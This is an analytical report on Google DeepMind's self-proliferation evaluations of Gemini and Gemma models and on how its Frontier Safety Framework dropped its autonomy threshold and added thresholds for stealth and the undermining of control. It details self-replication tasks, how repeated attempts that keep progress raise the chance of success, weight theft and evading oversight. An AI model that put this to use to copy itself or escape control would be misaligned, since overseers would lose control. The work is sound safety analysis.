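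The forecast of mid-2025 was too early if it meant that a Gemini model would reach one of those four levels by then, but the question was about frontier models in general, and another company's model could have reached one first. Self-proliferation was not among the four areas, so the result doesn't test any forecast the panel may have made about it. The forecast for the later date can't be checked yet, because 2027 has not begun.

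UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* provides more directly relevant evidence from outside Google. It found that some of the capabilities a model would need to evade human control are improving, and self-replication is one of the capabilities the institute tests for. This fits the panel's expectation of fast progress, but it doesn't show whether any model has reached the specific scores or levels the forecasters had in mind.

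Dafoe considered the forecasts thoughtful and reasonable, and he wanted future studies to include similar panels until someone showed that they didn't work. He also told 80,000 Hours about a statistical alternative called observational scaling laws. Researchers take existing models' results on complex tasks, adjust for how efficiently each model design uses computing power, and predict how future models will do with more computing power and data. For self-proliferation, this would work only if scores improve as models become more capable, and the comparison of Pro and Ultra gives some reason to doubt that scores measured in bits of assistance do so on the hardest tasks.

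## Gemini 1.5 and Gemma 2: more milestones passed, no Gemini task completed

Google repeated the self-proliferation tests on Gemini 1.5 Pro and reported the results in May 2024, the same month it published its first Frontier Safety Framework. According to Zvi's summary in *The Gemini 1.5 Report*, 1.5 Pro passed 56% of milestones (the smaller steps of a task, each tested separately), substantially more than earlier models. It passed every milestone in some tasks but did not complete any task from start to finish.

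That account is second-hand, but the exact counts appeared a month later in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 2* (2024), the technical report on a family of models whose weights anyone can download. It sets the largest Gemma 2 model beside two Gemini models on the same ten tasks:

| Model | Tasks completed end to end | Tasks with every milestone passed | Milestones passed | Bits of expert help needed for all tasks |
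|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 16 of 45 (36%) | 13,026 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 25 of 45 (56%) | 11,046 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 22 of 45 (49%) | 12,462 |

From 1.0 Ultra to 1.5 Pro, the number of failed milestones fell by almost a third, from 29 to 20, but the bits of help needed fell by only 15%. Nearly all the bits come from failed milestones, because a milestone that an agent passes once in ten runs adds only 3.3 bits. Ultra therefore needed about 450 bits per failed milestone and 1.5 Pro about 550. The simplest explanation is that 1.5 Pro passed the milestones that Ultra had been closest to passing and made little progress on the harder ones.

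An expert's choice among 16 suggestions counts as at most 8.1 bits, so 550 bits would take at least 68 such choices. Many of the failed milestones probably needed a human demonstration instead. The length of a demonstration affects its score, which is another reason to give little weight to a 15% change.

Extended in a straight line, the two measures also give different forecasts. With nine more milestones passed per generation, a model would pass all 45 after two or three further generations, while the total number of bits, falling by 1,980 per generation, would take five or six to reach zero. Two data points are too few to show which forecast is closer, and a model could complete an easy task long before either forecast came true.

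### How a model can pass every milestone and fail the task

Gemini 1.5 Pro passed every milestone in two tasks but completed neither task, which is possible because the agent gets several fresh tries at each milestone. UK AISI says expert help is meant for milestones that an agent has failed in all ten unguided runs, which suggests that one success in ten is enough to pass.

Suppose an agent attempts each of the three milestones in the Bitcoin wallet task ten times and succeeds three, five and four times. It has passed all three milestones, but multiplying the success rates gives a 6% chance of completing the whole task. Ten attempts at the whole task would all fail about 54% of the time. If the agent had passed each milestone just once, its estimated chance of completing the task would be one in 1,000, but the table would show the same result.

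*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), a study that ran agents ten times on each of 500 tasks, treats success in at least one of several runs as an optimistic bound on an agent's capabilities and success in every run as a pessimistic one. An agent with a 20% chance of success per run will succeed at least once in ten runs 89% of the time, but in all ten only about one time in ten million. For self-proliferation, the optimistic bound is the relevant one for steps that are easy to repeat, such as downloading software. Reliability matters more when a mistake has serious consequences, as when an agent sends its only money to the wrong address.

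In a whole run, the agent's mistakes can also affect later steps. If it creates a wallet but doesn't save the password, it passes that milestone but may then be unable to generate an address.

### Would more attempts be enough?

Zvi took the 56% as a success rate and said that "in theory with enough attempts it could get interesting". The tasks have 4.5 milestones on average. If an agent passed each milestone of a five-milestone task 56% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete the task in about 5.5% of runs (0.56^5) and would have about a 43% chance of completing it at least once in ten runs.

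The 56% figure is the share of the 45 milestones that 1.5 Pro passed. A milestone counts once whether the agent passes it in one run out of ten or in all ten, so the chance of passing a milestone on a given attempt could be much lower or higher than 56%.

Milestones also differ in difficulty. If an agent's success rates on five milestones are 100%, 100%, 70%, 10% and 0%, the average is 56% but the agent never completes the task. Multiplying the rates gives the chance of completing the task, and for a 56% average over five milestones that chance is at most 5.5%, when all the rates are equal. The real results were very uneven, and the 20 milestones that 1.5 Pro failed included at least one in each of eight tasks.

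The failure to complete any task is evidence against a uniform 56% chance of passing each milestone. At that rate, a run of a five-milestone task would succeed about 5.5% of the time. If the team had run ten such tasks ten times each, the chance of seeing no successes would have been only about 0.3%.

But Zvi's worry doesn't depend on the 56%, because an agent can fail a milestone ten times in a row and still have some chance of passing it. It then matters how quickly the risk grows with repeated attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) showed that this depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails.

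They compared two extreme cases. In one, every failure sends the agent back to the start, so it has to pass all the milestones in an unbroken run. In the other, the agent keeps every milestone it has passed and only has to retry the current one. If each milestone has the same small success rate p, and B is the number of attempts at single milestones, the chance of completing a task with k milestones is roughly:

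- B × p^k if each failure erases all progress
- (B × p)^k / k! if the agent keeps its progress

As long as success is still rare, doubling the number of attempts doubles the chance of success in the first case and multiplies it by 2^k in the second, or by 16 for a task with four milestones.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied this to a result from the March 2024 study, which is cited here from their paper. On the task of implementing a research paper, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra each failed all ten unguided runs at each of the four milestones. Google DeepMind estimated the chance of completing the task in one run at below one in 2,700. If a failure erases all progress, the 40 failures show with 97.5% confidence that the chance of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 185 attempts at single milestones. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, they show this for only up to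 ten attempts.

Real self-proliferation would probably fall between the two cases, and for many steps it would be closer to the second. Software that an agent installs, for example, usually stays installed. But a cloud provider could undo several steps at once by closing the agent's account. Someone who wanted an agent to succeed could make nearly all of its progress permanent by saving a copy of its machine after each step.

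These calculations assume that the agent's chance at each milestone never rises above the rate in the tests, whatever has happened before. This assumption can fail if an agent learns from its mistakes or finds a route that skips a milestone, as agents often did in the experiments by Højmark and colleagues. Attempts can also share a cause of success or failure. If a website blocks all automated sign-ups, the hundredth attempt will fail for the same reason as the first. But if an agent passes each of two milestones half the time, and always passes or fails both together, it will pass both half the time, whereas multiplying the two rates gives a quarter.

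So 1.5 Pro might well have completed the two tasks in which it passed every milestone if it had been given more attempts. The published counts give no reason to expect the same for the other eight tasks, though they don't rule it out.

### How worrying the results were

Zvi found "nothing actively scary" in Gemini 1.5 Pro, and he thought its safety testing seemed robust given what people already knew about similar models. Outside experts had tested the model for several weeks and could turn its safety features down or off, whereas the outside testers of 1.0 Ultra had mostly worked with the filters on. The findings he relayed from them covered hacking, weapons and the treatment of different social groups, but not self-proliferation.

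In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (October 2024), Shah, Farquhar and Dragan wrote that they considered the company's tests of Gemini 1.5 sufficient to rule out extreme risk with high confidence. They were replying to critics who had pointed out that the Frontier Safety Framework contained no commitments. They accepted the criticism but argued that what ultimately matters is whether a company does the safety work.

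Their confidence about self-proliferation seems justified for the agent that Google DeepMind tested, which failed ten tasks, all easier than actual self-proliferation. It is less justified for a better agent that someone else might have built from the same model.

### How much of the improvement came from the testers

In her July 2024 talk, Phuong said that in the two or three months between 1.0 Ultra and 1.5 Pro, scores rose by about 20% on most of the company's dangerous capability benchmarks and by 10% on some of the persuasion measures. She said the team then gained roughly another 30% from a few weeks of elicitation.

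Phuong did not say whether she meant percentage points or relative increases. The self-proliferation milestones fit percentage points, because the share passed rose by 20 points, from 36% to 56%. The relative increase was 56%.

The 20% figure leaves out a lot of variation among the scores in Google DeepMind's comparison. On InterCode-CTF, a set of fairly easy hacking exercises, the success rate rose from 37% for Ultra to 82% for 1.5 Pro. Neither model solved any of the 13 harder exercises based on the Hack the Box platform. The share of people the model persuaded to look up a piece of information for it fell from 18% to 12%.

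More surprisingly, a few weeks of elicitation work by the testers apparently raised scores more than a new generation of the model had. Anyone who plots scores over time therefore needs to know how much elicitation effort went into each one. Suppose an older model scores 30 out of 100 with little elicitation. Its successor scores 50 with the same effort, and 80 after the testers improve its prompts and tools. A graph of only the 30 and the 80 would make the model appear to have improved by 50 points, when 30 of those points came from the testers' work.

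Rerunning the old model with the new prompts and tools separates their effect from the new model's fairly well, though not perfectly, because a better model may gain more from the same tools.

Better elicitation probably explains little of the rise from 16 to 25 milestones. In the Gemma 2 report, Google DeepMind refers readers to the March 2024 study for its methods, and Phuong said the elicitation gains came on top of the gains between models. If elicitation did play little part, the rise is a reasonable guide to how much the model improved, but 25 is probably an underestimate of what 1.5 Pro could have done.

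Phuong concluded that the trend was "really steep" and that the company needed harder tests and clear thresholds for taking action. Whether an ability comes from a better model or a better scaffold makes no difference to the immediate danger, since an attacker can use both. But it matters for forecasting, because a team doing elicitation for the first time may find several easy improvements at once, and there is no reason to expect the same jump every few months.

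Evaluators still have this problem in 2026. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* showed that raising the limit testers set on how much computing power an agent may use during a test changes both the agent's measured capability and how fast the most advanced models appear to be improving.

### Gemma 2, a model anyone can download

Because Gemma 2's weights are public, an agent built on it could copy itself without stealing them. Google could not withdraw the model if someone later found a way to make it dangerous. Users can also fine-tune it and build their own scaffolds, so elicitation continues after the developer finishes testing. Google DeepMind acknowledged the "inherent risk" of an irreversible release, but expected it to have a negligible effect on overall risk because larger and more powerful open models were already available.

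Google DeepMind tested the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. It passed 22 milestones, six more than Gemini 1.0 Ultra and three fewer than Gemini 1.5 Pro. But it completed no task, not even installing a Bitcoin wallet, which Google DeepMind considered the easiest.

Gemma 2, which is freely downloadable, had passed more milestones than Ultra, Google's most capable model five months earlier. Some of that lead could be luck. If one success in ten runs counts as a pass, an agent with a 7% chance of completing a milestone per run will pass it about half the time, and a few such milestones could shift the total noticeably. Gemma 2's number of bits was only 4% lower than Ultra's. The hacking results were also mixed. Gemma 2 solved more InterCode-CTF exercises than Ultra (34 against 28, out of 76) but fewer of Google DeepMind's own (one against three, out of 13). It is safer to conclude that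 the two models were roughly equal. Even so, keeping Ultra's weights private had restricted access to this level of ability for less than half a year.

The model card for Gemma 2, Google's *Gemma* (2024), lists one success in ten challenges under "Self-proliferation early warning". This matches the number of tasks in which Gemma 2 passed every milestone separately. It could easily be mistaken for a completed task, but the technical report is clear that the model completed none from start to finish.

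Google also says on the card that its safety test results, including those for large-scale harms, were within acceptable thresholds for its internal policies. It gives no threshold for self-proliferation, so readers can't tell how many more milestones Gemma 2 would have had to pass for Google to keep the weights private.

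## How the Frontier Safety Framework dropped its autonomy threshold

When Google DeepMind published the results for Gemini 1.5 and Gemma 2, Google's Frontier Safety Framework had a Critical Capability Level for self-proliferation, which the company called autonomy. Google removed it on 4 February 2025, less than nine months after introducing it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page lists four versions of the policy:

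| Version | Autonomy | Machine learning research | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | One critical level | Two critical levels | Left to future work |
| 2.0, February 2025 | Removed | Two critical levels, reworded | Two critical levels for "instrumental reasoning" |
| 3.0, September 2025 | None | Two critical levels, reworded again | The same two levels, now "illustrative only" |
| 3.1, April 2026 | None | The same two levels as in 3.0 | One lower, "tracked" level for stealth and situational awareness |

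### The 2024 threshold and the ten tasks

Under version 1.0, a model reached "Autonomy level 1" if it could acquire resources autonomously and use them to "run and sustain additional copies of itself on hardware it rents". Google described this as a model "expanding its effective capacity in the world". The definition closely follows the self-proliferation sequence but omits the last step, improvement. Google covered that step with the two levels for machine learning research.

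Most of the ten self-proliferation tasks correspond to some part of this definition:

| Part of the threshold | Tasks that test it | What the tasks leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring resources | Email setup, Bitcoin wallet, building a product, celebrity endorsement | Earning enough to cover the costs |
| Running copies of itself | Installing a model, installing a web agent | Obtaining its own weights |
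| Sustaining the copies | Inference efficiency, in part, because cheaper copies need less income | Paying the bills and staying online for months |
| Hardware it rents | None | Renting the machines, which the tester supplies |

Of the other three tasks, distillation and implementing a paper fit the machine learning levels better, and tracking an employee fits neither.

Google wanted its early warning tests to be easy enough for a model to pass while it was still three months of fine-tuning or a sixfold increase in effective compute away from a critical level. (Effective compute combines a model's size, data, algorithms and computing power into one number.) But version 1.0 of the framework set no pass mark for autonomy, so outsiders could not tell how close Gemini 1.5 Pro's 25 milestones were to triggering a response.

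Google also had not decided how it would respond if a model reached a critical level. It described several levels of security and several levels of safeguards for released models, and planned to match them to the critical levels later. It also left the risk of AI systems "acting adversarially against humans" to future work. The autonomy threshold was officially about misuse, although a model that could run copies of itself for a criminal could presumably also do so for its own ends.

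In *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework*, a commentator welcomed machine learning research as a separate category, "especially if we think it is not covered by Autonomy". Nine months later, the framework dropped its autonomy threshold, which raised the question of whether the remaining categories covered autonomy.

### Google's reasons for removing it

Google explained the removal in a footnote to version 2.0, writing that most of the advanced risk behind the threshold was "now covered by our misalignment section". For misuse, its threat models suggested that "no heightened deployment mitigations would be necessary" and that security at about level 2 would be adequate. The levels come from a scale that RAND, an American research organisation, developed for protecting model weights.

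Google DeepMind's announcement of the update, *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), covers the new security recommendations and the new work on misalignment but does not mention the removal of the autonomy threshold. Autonomy was more prominent in the previous year's announcement of version 1.0, which gave "exceptional agency" as one of two examples of capabilities that could cause severe harm, according to the text reposted in *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*.

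The security level can't explain the removal by itself, because Google recommended the same level for the thresholds it kept on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The claim about deployment mitigations matters more. These are safeguards on models offered to customers, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests and filtering users' requests. For every misuse threshold in version 2.0, Google required developers to build safeguards and write a safety case, a reasoned argument that they had made the risk acceptably small, which a governance body would review before general release. A capability that needed no extra safeguards would not have fit among those thresholds.

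Google did not publish the threat models behind this judgement, but part of the reasoning is easy to infer. A customer who uses Gemini through Google's servers can't copy the model without the weights. Someone who steals the weights can remove the safety training and run the model without Google's filters. Better safeguards would do little in either case. They could help in a third case, where an agent running on Google's servers earns money and uses it to install a different, public model elsewhere. Google could train Gemini to refuse such work, or watch for it and close the account.

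The footnote also seems inconsistent with Google's earlier worry that self-proliferation might be "especially difficult to constrain" if well-equipped backers supported it. By February 2025 Google thought ordinary safeguards were enough but did not explain what had changed.

### What version 2.0 listed instead

Google revised its two existing machine learning thresholds. The first had covered a model that could, for example, triple the pace of algorithmic progress at a leading laboratory. It now covered a model that could make AI progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, for example by doubling its pace. The second covered a model that could fully automate AI research and development "at a competitive cost". Google named this threshold "Machine Learning R&D autonomy level 1", which is easy to confuse with the autonomy threshold it had just removed, but it does not concern a model's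 ability to rent servers or copy itself.

Google DeepMind recommended security level 3 for the first and level 4 for the second, well above what it had thought autonomy required. It argued that if the ability to automate AI development spread uncontrolled, society might struggle to manage and adapt to the pace of progress.

A new section on misalignment covered deceptive alignment, which Google defined as the risk that AI systems "purposefully undermine human control over AI systems". The section's two thresholds concern instrumental reasoning, which broadly means working out which actions would serve a goal. A model reaches Level 1 when this reasoning gives it enough situational awareness and stealth that, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Stealth here means an "ability to circumvent basic oversight mechanisms". A model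 reaches Level 2 when Google cannot rule this out even if people monitor the model's outputs, including its written reasoning.

For a model at Level 1, Google proposed an automated monitor that reads the model's written reasoning and looks for signs of such plans. Google had no solution yet for Level 2. Google DeepMind said version 1.0 had focused primarily on misuse. It also said the field should prepare for deceptive alignment, even though nobody yet knew how likely models were to develop the necessary capabilities.

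### Version 3.0 strengthens one part and weakens another

*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) presented version 3.0 as an expansion to cover models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down. That description is fair for machine learning research. Google moved this domain out of the misuse section, partly because skill at AI research may indicate a "heightened ability to undermine human control of models". It also began to require a safety case before large-scale use of such a model inside the company, as well as before release. According to Flynn and colleagues, it did so because a model this capable has a "potential for undirected action" and because developers are likely to use it in making and deploying AI.

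Google also pointed out that securing these models' weights protects against a model that tries to escape by stealing its own weights. The 2024 autonomy threshold had not covered escape.

Google kept the definitions of the instrumental reasoning levels but called the section "illustrative only" because the approach was at such an early stage. It attached no security levels to them and no criteria for deciding whether a model's risk was acceptable. It also dropped version 2.0's request that developers write safety cases for deceptive alignment and test them by having a red team attack the safeguards.

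This weakened the footnote from seven months earlier, which had relied on the misalignment section to cover most of the advanced risk from autonomy. Version 2.0 had already called that section exploratory, and version 3.0 kept it only as an illustration. Under version 3.0, a model that reached no critical level posed an acceptable level of severe risk. Read literally, this rule would have cleared a model that could pay for and run its own copies, as long as it reached none of the remaining thresholds. Google released both Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro while this version was in force.

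### Version 3.1 and the tracked level

In April 2026, Google combined misalignment and machine learning research into a single domain. It also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which sit below the critical levels and are meant for identifying risks of "significant but not severe" harm. One of them, Stealth and Situational Awareness, repeats the old Level 1 almost word for word. Google dropped the old Level 2, so the next thresholds above the tracked level in the domain are the two for machine learning research.

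In an update to their post, Flynn and colleagues wrote that tracked levels would help the company "spot and evaluate potential less extreme risks sooner". Google gave no specific reason for merging the two domains. A member of GovAI, an AI policy research group, suggested in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the two domains have similar threat models and need similar safeguards. This fits version 3.0, in which Google already treated skill at AI research as a possible sign that a model could undermine control.

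Unlike the illustrative levels, the tracked level has practical consequences. Once a model reaches it, Google says it will periodically assess the risk of misalignment, including the risk from sensitive uses inside the company, and add safeguards if it finds the risk unacceptable. But Google can accept the risk if it judges the model "very unlikely to possess the propensities" needed for significant harm, although Shevlane and colleagues had advised developers to set propensity aside at first.

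The GovAI analyst called the level's definition "notably vague" and said it was unclear which tests would show that a model had reached the level. The analyst also thought this was arguably the most important tracked level to get right. The level's ranking is also odd, because Google classes the harm as less than severe even though the definition concerns a model that might significantly undermine human control.

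Version 3.1 was still the newest in late September 2026, according to Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026). The following month, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) grouped the company's assessments of the tracked level and the research thresholds under the heading "Loss of Control".

### Do the later thresholds cover the first?

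The argument that they do is that self-copying would require stealth. To steal its own weights, Gemini would have to get past Google's monitoring and security, and a model that could do this unaided would already have reached the stealth level. Its copies would also have to stay hidden, because a cloud provider that recognised a runaway agent could close its account.

On this view, copying multiplies whatever else the model can do and isn't a separate kind of harm. If the copies attack computer networks or help someone make a weapon, the misuse thresholds apply, and if they build better AI, the research thresholds do. A company with limited time for testing should then focus on whether a model can evade control, since people can clean up the copies of a model that can't.

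The opposing argument is that some people might want the copies to exist. A criminal group that had stolen a model's weights could tell it to earn money and expand. The model would not need to deceive its overseers, because they would want it to spread, and they could do much of the work of hiding it from cloud providers. It would also not need to be good at AI research, since plenty of people can run a small online business and keep its servers working without being able to train a language model.

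A few invented models show where the thresholds come apart:

| Invented model | 2024 autonomy level | Research levels | Stealth level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs a profitable business and copies itself for a criminal group, but is poor at evading oversight | Reached | Not reached | Not reached |
| Can hide sabotage from its overseers, but can't earn money or manage servers | Not reached | Not reached | Reached |
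| Can steal its own weights and pay for servers to run them | Reached | Not necessarily reached | Reached |
| Can do the work of any AI research team at Google | Almost certainly reached | Reached | Uncertain |

The research thresholds are a poor substitute for the autonomy threshold. A model that could replace Google's researchers could almost certainly rent a server, but models would probably be able to rent servers long before they could replace researchers. The lower of the two research thresholds also now applies only after a model has accelerated AI progress. In version 2.0 it covered a model that "can or has been used" to do so, but since version 3.0 it has covered only one that "has been used" that way.

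The later versions deal with escape better than version 1.0 did, but they leave a gap around people who deliberately run self-sustaining agents. The only published answer to that threat is the claim in the footnote that ordinary safeguards and level 2 security are enough. This is plausible for Gemini as long as Google keeps the weights secret, because these people would first have to steal them. It is much less reassuring for downloadable models like Gemma 2.

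In version 3.1, Google raised its recommendation for all the remaining misuse thresholds from level 2 to "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal or other non-state groups. Autonomy no longer had a threshold, so Google did not have to reconsider whether level 2 was still enough for it.

Removing the threshold also made progress harder to follow. The autonomy level described something observable, a model paying for a server and keeping a copy of itself running there. The stealth level depends on what Google believes it can rule out, which leaves more room for judgement. Since Google designs its early warning tests around its thresholds, it also no longer had a formal reason to repeat the self-proliferation tasks or publish their results, though it remained free to do both.

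Google could have kept autonomy as a lower priority. OpenAI did something similar with autonomous replication, according to a comparison of company policies in *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025). Google had no lower-priority tier in February 2025, but it now has one, made up of tracked levels. A tracked level for self-proliferation would suit a capability that Google considers worth watching but not yet severe, and the company has said it may add tracked levels for other risks.

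## Gemini 2.0 and 2.5: reports without a self-proliferation score

Google dropped the autonomy threshold in February 2025. Its later model cards for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Pro Preview and 2.5 Deep Think give no self-proliferation score, and neither do the sections on frontier safety and outside testing in its technical report, *Gemini 2.5*.

The public record on Gemini 2.0 is especially thin. Google published its *Gemini 2.0 Flash Model Card* (2025) on 15 April, ten weeks after the release date of 5 February given in Epoch AI's database of AI models (*Gemini 2.0 Flash (Feb 2025)*). Google said it had run tests under its Frontier Safety Framework but gave no results. It promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences". Google released the larger 2.0 Pro only as an experimental model, and Google DeepMind lists no card for it.

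The Gemini team later reported some Gemini 2.0 results as a comparison for 2.5. It found little difference between the two generations on the hacking exercises from the March 2024 study, because both solved nearly all the easy and medium exercises and hardly any of the hardest. So Google DeepMind was still running one part of that study in 2025, and it could presumably have continued the self-proliferation part too.

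### The missing model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. It labelled the model "experimental", but Zvi's *Gemini 2.5 is the New SoTA* pointed out that this was "a rather widespread release". The newsletter Transformer, in *Google breaks its promises*, called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory and noted that Google's announcement did not mention safety.

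*Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) describes three commitments Google had made to report on the safety of its models. At the White House in July 2023, Google agreed to publish a report on every major public release that was more powerful than the existing state of the art, including tests of dangerous capabilities as far as it could responsibly disclose them. That October, it accepted a G7 code of conduct with a similar commitment to public reporting. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it promised to be open about its risk assessments and to explain what part governments and other outsiders played in them.

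Google DeepMind told Nolan and Kahn on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google published the first version of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, three weeks after releasing the model. Google again listed its Frontier Safety Framework tests without results and wrote that a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon".

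Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, called the card "meager". He suggested that Google either hadn't finished its safety tests or had decided to withhold the results until it released the model to everyone, according to Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. Another critic, Thomas Woodside, pointed out that Google had published no dangerous capability results since mid-2024, according to Dataconomy's *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (2025).

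Google told Kahn and Nolan that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate", and that it would publish a fuller technical report once the finished model was generally available. The card partly supports Google on Bankston's first point, because it lists the Framework tests among those Google carried out before release. But it gives no dates or results for them, so outsiders could not check the claim.

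Google added the results soon afterwards. The 9 May update of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) has about ten pages on dangerous capabilities, and its introduction no longer includes the promise of separate reports. Google made the model generally available on 17 June, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, and published the technical report the same month.

Much of the dispute is about whether "release" means general availability or the day the public could start using the model. Google added its results to the card at some point between 16 April and 9 May, more than five weeks before general availability but more than three weeks, and perhaps more than six, after the public could start using the model. The second definition fits the purpose of the promises better, since a model can do harm as soon as people have access to it.

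In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of "a troubling breach of trust". They asked it to define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible, and to say which outside bodies test each model and when. Google DeepMind replied that it was meeting its commitments and that UK AISI was among the testers of Gemini 2.5, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025). The company had left UK AISI's role open in April, and its reply still did not address the timing of the tests. Google told *Time* magazine that it had shared the model with UK AISI only after the March release.

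As the reporters describe them, none of these promises required companies to test particular capabilities, so Google could have kept them all on time without publishing anything about self-proliferation.

### What Google told the OECD

On 22 April 2025, between the two versions of the 2.5 Pro card, Google published a report for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which monitors how companies apply the G7 code. Google (2025) wrote that it evaluates its models "for risks such as self-proliferation", along with hacking, persuasion and harms to children. It used the same sentence in two answers and did not name a model or give a score in either.

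The statement is hard to reconcile with the model cards. Google may have run the self-proliferation tests on Gemini 2.5 without publishing the results, since it no longer had a formal reason to publish them under its policy.

Google may also have been describing its testing programme as a whole, including work from 2024. Persuasion is one clue, because it was in the March 2024 study, like self-proliferation, but was not among the four areas that Google reported on 17 days later. Google also chose Gemini 1.5 as its example of outside testing for the OECD. But it can't simply have copied an old description, because elsewhere in the same report it explained the thresholds it had adopted in February.

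A third possibility is that Google was using the word broadly. Phuong's team had counted machine learning work as part of self-proliferation, and Google did test Gemini 2.5 on that. The statement would then be true, but it wouldn't show whether the new models could open accounts, earn money or install copies of themselves.

The second explanation seems most likely, though there is little evidence for it. The OECD report is a reason not to conclude that Google had stopped testing for self-proliferation, but it doesn't show how well Gemini 2.5 would have done.

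### How RE-Bench works

The closest thing to a self-proliferation result for Gemini 2.5 is its score on RE-Bench, a public set of seven machine learning research tasks used to compare AI agents with human experts. RE-Bench is relevant mainly to the last step of self-proliferation, in which an agent improves itself. In one task, the agent must speed up a script for fine-tuning a language model without changing the resulting model. In another, it must build a language model without using division or exponentiation, which standard designs rely on.

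The Gemini team ran five of the seven tasks. It left out fine-tuning GPT-2 to answer questions and building a scaffold for programming problems because both need internet access, which Google DeepMind disallowed for security reasons. The company had also removed five hacking exercises for the same reason, according to Google's May card.

A ban on internet access would also rule out many of the self-proliferation tasks, since an agent can't open an email account offline. Google didn't give this as a reason for the missing score, and it can't be the whole explanation. Gemma 2's hacking score was calculated from the reduced number of exercises, so Google had apparently removed those five by June 2024, when it was still running the self-proliferation tasks.

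Each RE-Bench task has its own unit, such as seconds or a measure of prediction error. To put them on one scale, the testers convert each result y into a normalised score:

score = (y − y_s) / (y_r − y_s)

Here y_s is the result of the poor but valid solution the agent starts with, and y_r is the result of a good solution written by the task's author. An agent that doesn't improve on the starting result scores 0, and one that matches the author's result scores 1.

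In an invented example, the starting script takes 300 seconds and the author's takes 100. An agent that cuts the time to 140 seconds scores 0.8, and one that cuts it to 50 scores 1.25. Equal gains in score aren't always equally hard. Cutting the time from 300 seconds to 250 adds 0.25, and so does cutting it from 100 to 50, which would probably take much more ingenuity.

The agent has 32 hours for each task, split into many short runs or fewer long ones. The Gemini team tried 43 runs of 45 minutes and 16 runs of two hours. Short runs suit an agent that occasionally has a good idea but soon gets stuck, while long runs suit one that keeps making progress.

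For most tasks, only the best run counts. To estimate how much luck affects the best score, the team did more runs than the budget allowed, 64 short ones and 24 long ones. It then drew many random samples of 43 short runs or 16 long runs and took the best score in each sample. The spread of those scores gives a confidence interval. For one task, the team used the average score instead, because the agent can't see its own score and wouldn't know which run to submit.

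### How Gemini 2.5 Pro scored

Gemini 2.5 Pro's best runs scored between 50% and 125% of the best human-written solutions, and on two tasks they beat the human experts. In the task of building a language model without division or exponentiation, one run borrowed from MLP-Mixer, an existing design that depends less on those operations. The Gemini team called this a "non-trivial insight" and attributed it to the model's wide knowledge of the research literature.

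These results are impressive, but they depend heavily on counting the best of many runs. In the May card, Google gave the March version of 2.5 Pro an average normalised score of 0.73, recalculated using METR's method. A few pages later, it left in an older statement that the model averaged "roughly 10-30% of human expert performance".

Both figures could be right if the lower one describes a typical attempt. Suppose an agent scores 0.1 in 19 runs out of 20 and 0.9 in the other. Its average is 0.14, but the best of 43 runs will score 0.9 about 89% of the time. Counting the best run is fair for research, where a failed attempt wastes little except computing time and the agent can see which attempt worked.

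Counting the best run also means a single case of cheating could decide the result. Google DeepMind therefore checked how the top-scoring agents had earned their scores, and found that their methods were plausible and did not obviously exploit flaws in the scoring.

The agent ran in a METR scaffold with minimal adjustment, although Google had told the OECD that it tries to give models appropriate scaffolding and "other augmentations". A scaffold designed for Gemini might have raised the scores.

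### Why the alert threshold was above human level

Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reach Google DeepMind's alert threshold for machine learning research. The threshold is an average score across the tasks. The company has not published that score, but set it above human performance.

The Gemini team says that matching human experts on RE-Bench is less alarming than it may sound, because the tasks are unusually easy for AI systems. They need little background knowledge about a particular project, and they are short enough for a human expert to make significant progress in eight hours. The corresponding Critical Capability Level is full automation of AI research and development, which includes choosing what to work on and keeping large projects going for months. RE-Bench covers only a small part of this.

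The argument is sound but incomplete. A model could beat experts at speeding up scripts and still be a poor replacement for a research team. But because the threshold is unpublished, outsiders can't tell how far 2.5 Pro fell short of it.

Google's reasons for ruling out the critical level also changed. In the May card, Google described the model as "still far from matching human performance" on RE-Bench. In June, the Gemini team acknowledged that the gap had shrunk and relied on the threshold being higher than human performance. The gap with human experts, which readers could at least roughly judge for themselves, had become less useful as reassurance. This doesn't show that anyone moved the threshold, and the May wording may have been left over from before the recalculation.

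The team had a weaker argument that Gemini was below the lower research threshold, which concerned faster AI progress. Its verdict on whether Gemini had reached the threshold was "likely no", but it had no dedicated test. It reasoned that a model below the alert threshold for full automation probably couldn't speed up much of the research process either. Yet a model might speed up researchers a great deal without being able to do whole tasks alone. The team made the same point about hacking, where it wrote that tests of autonomous attacks can't rule out significant help to human attackers.

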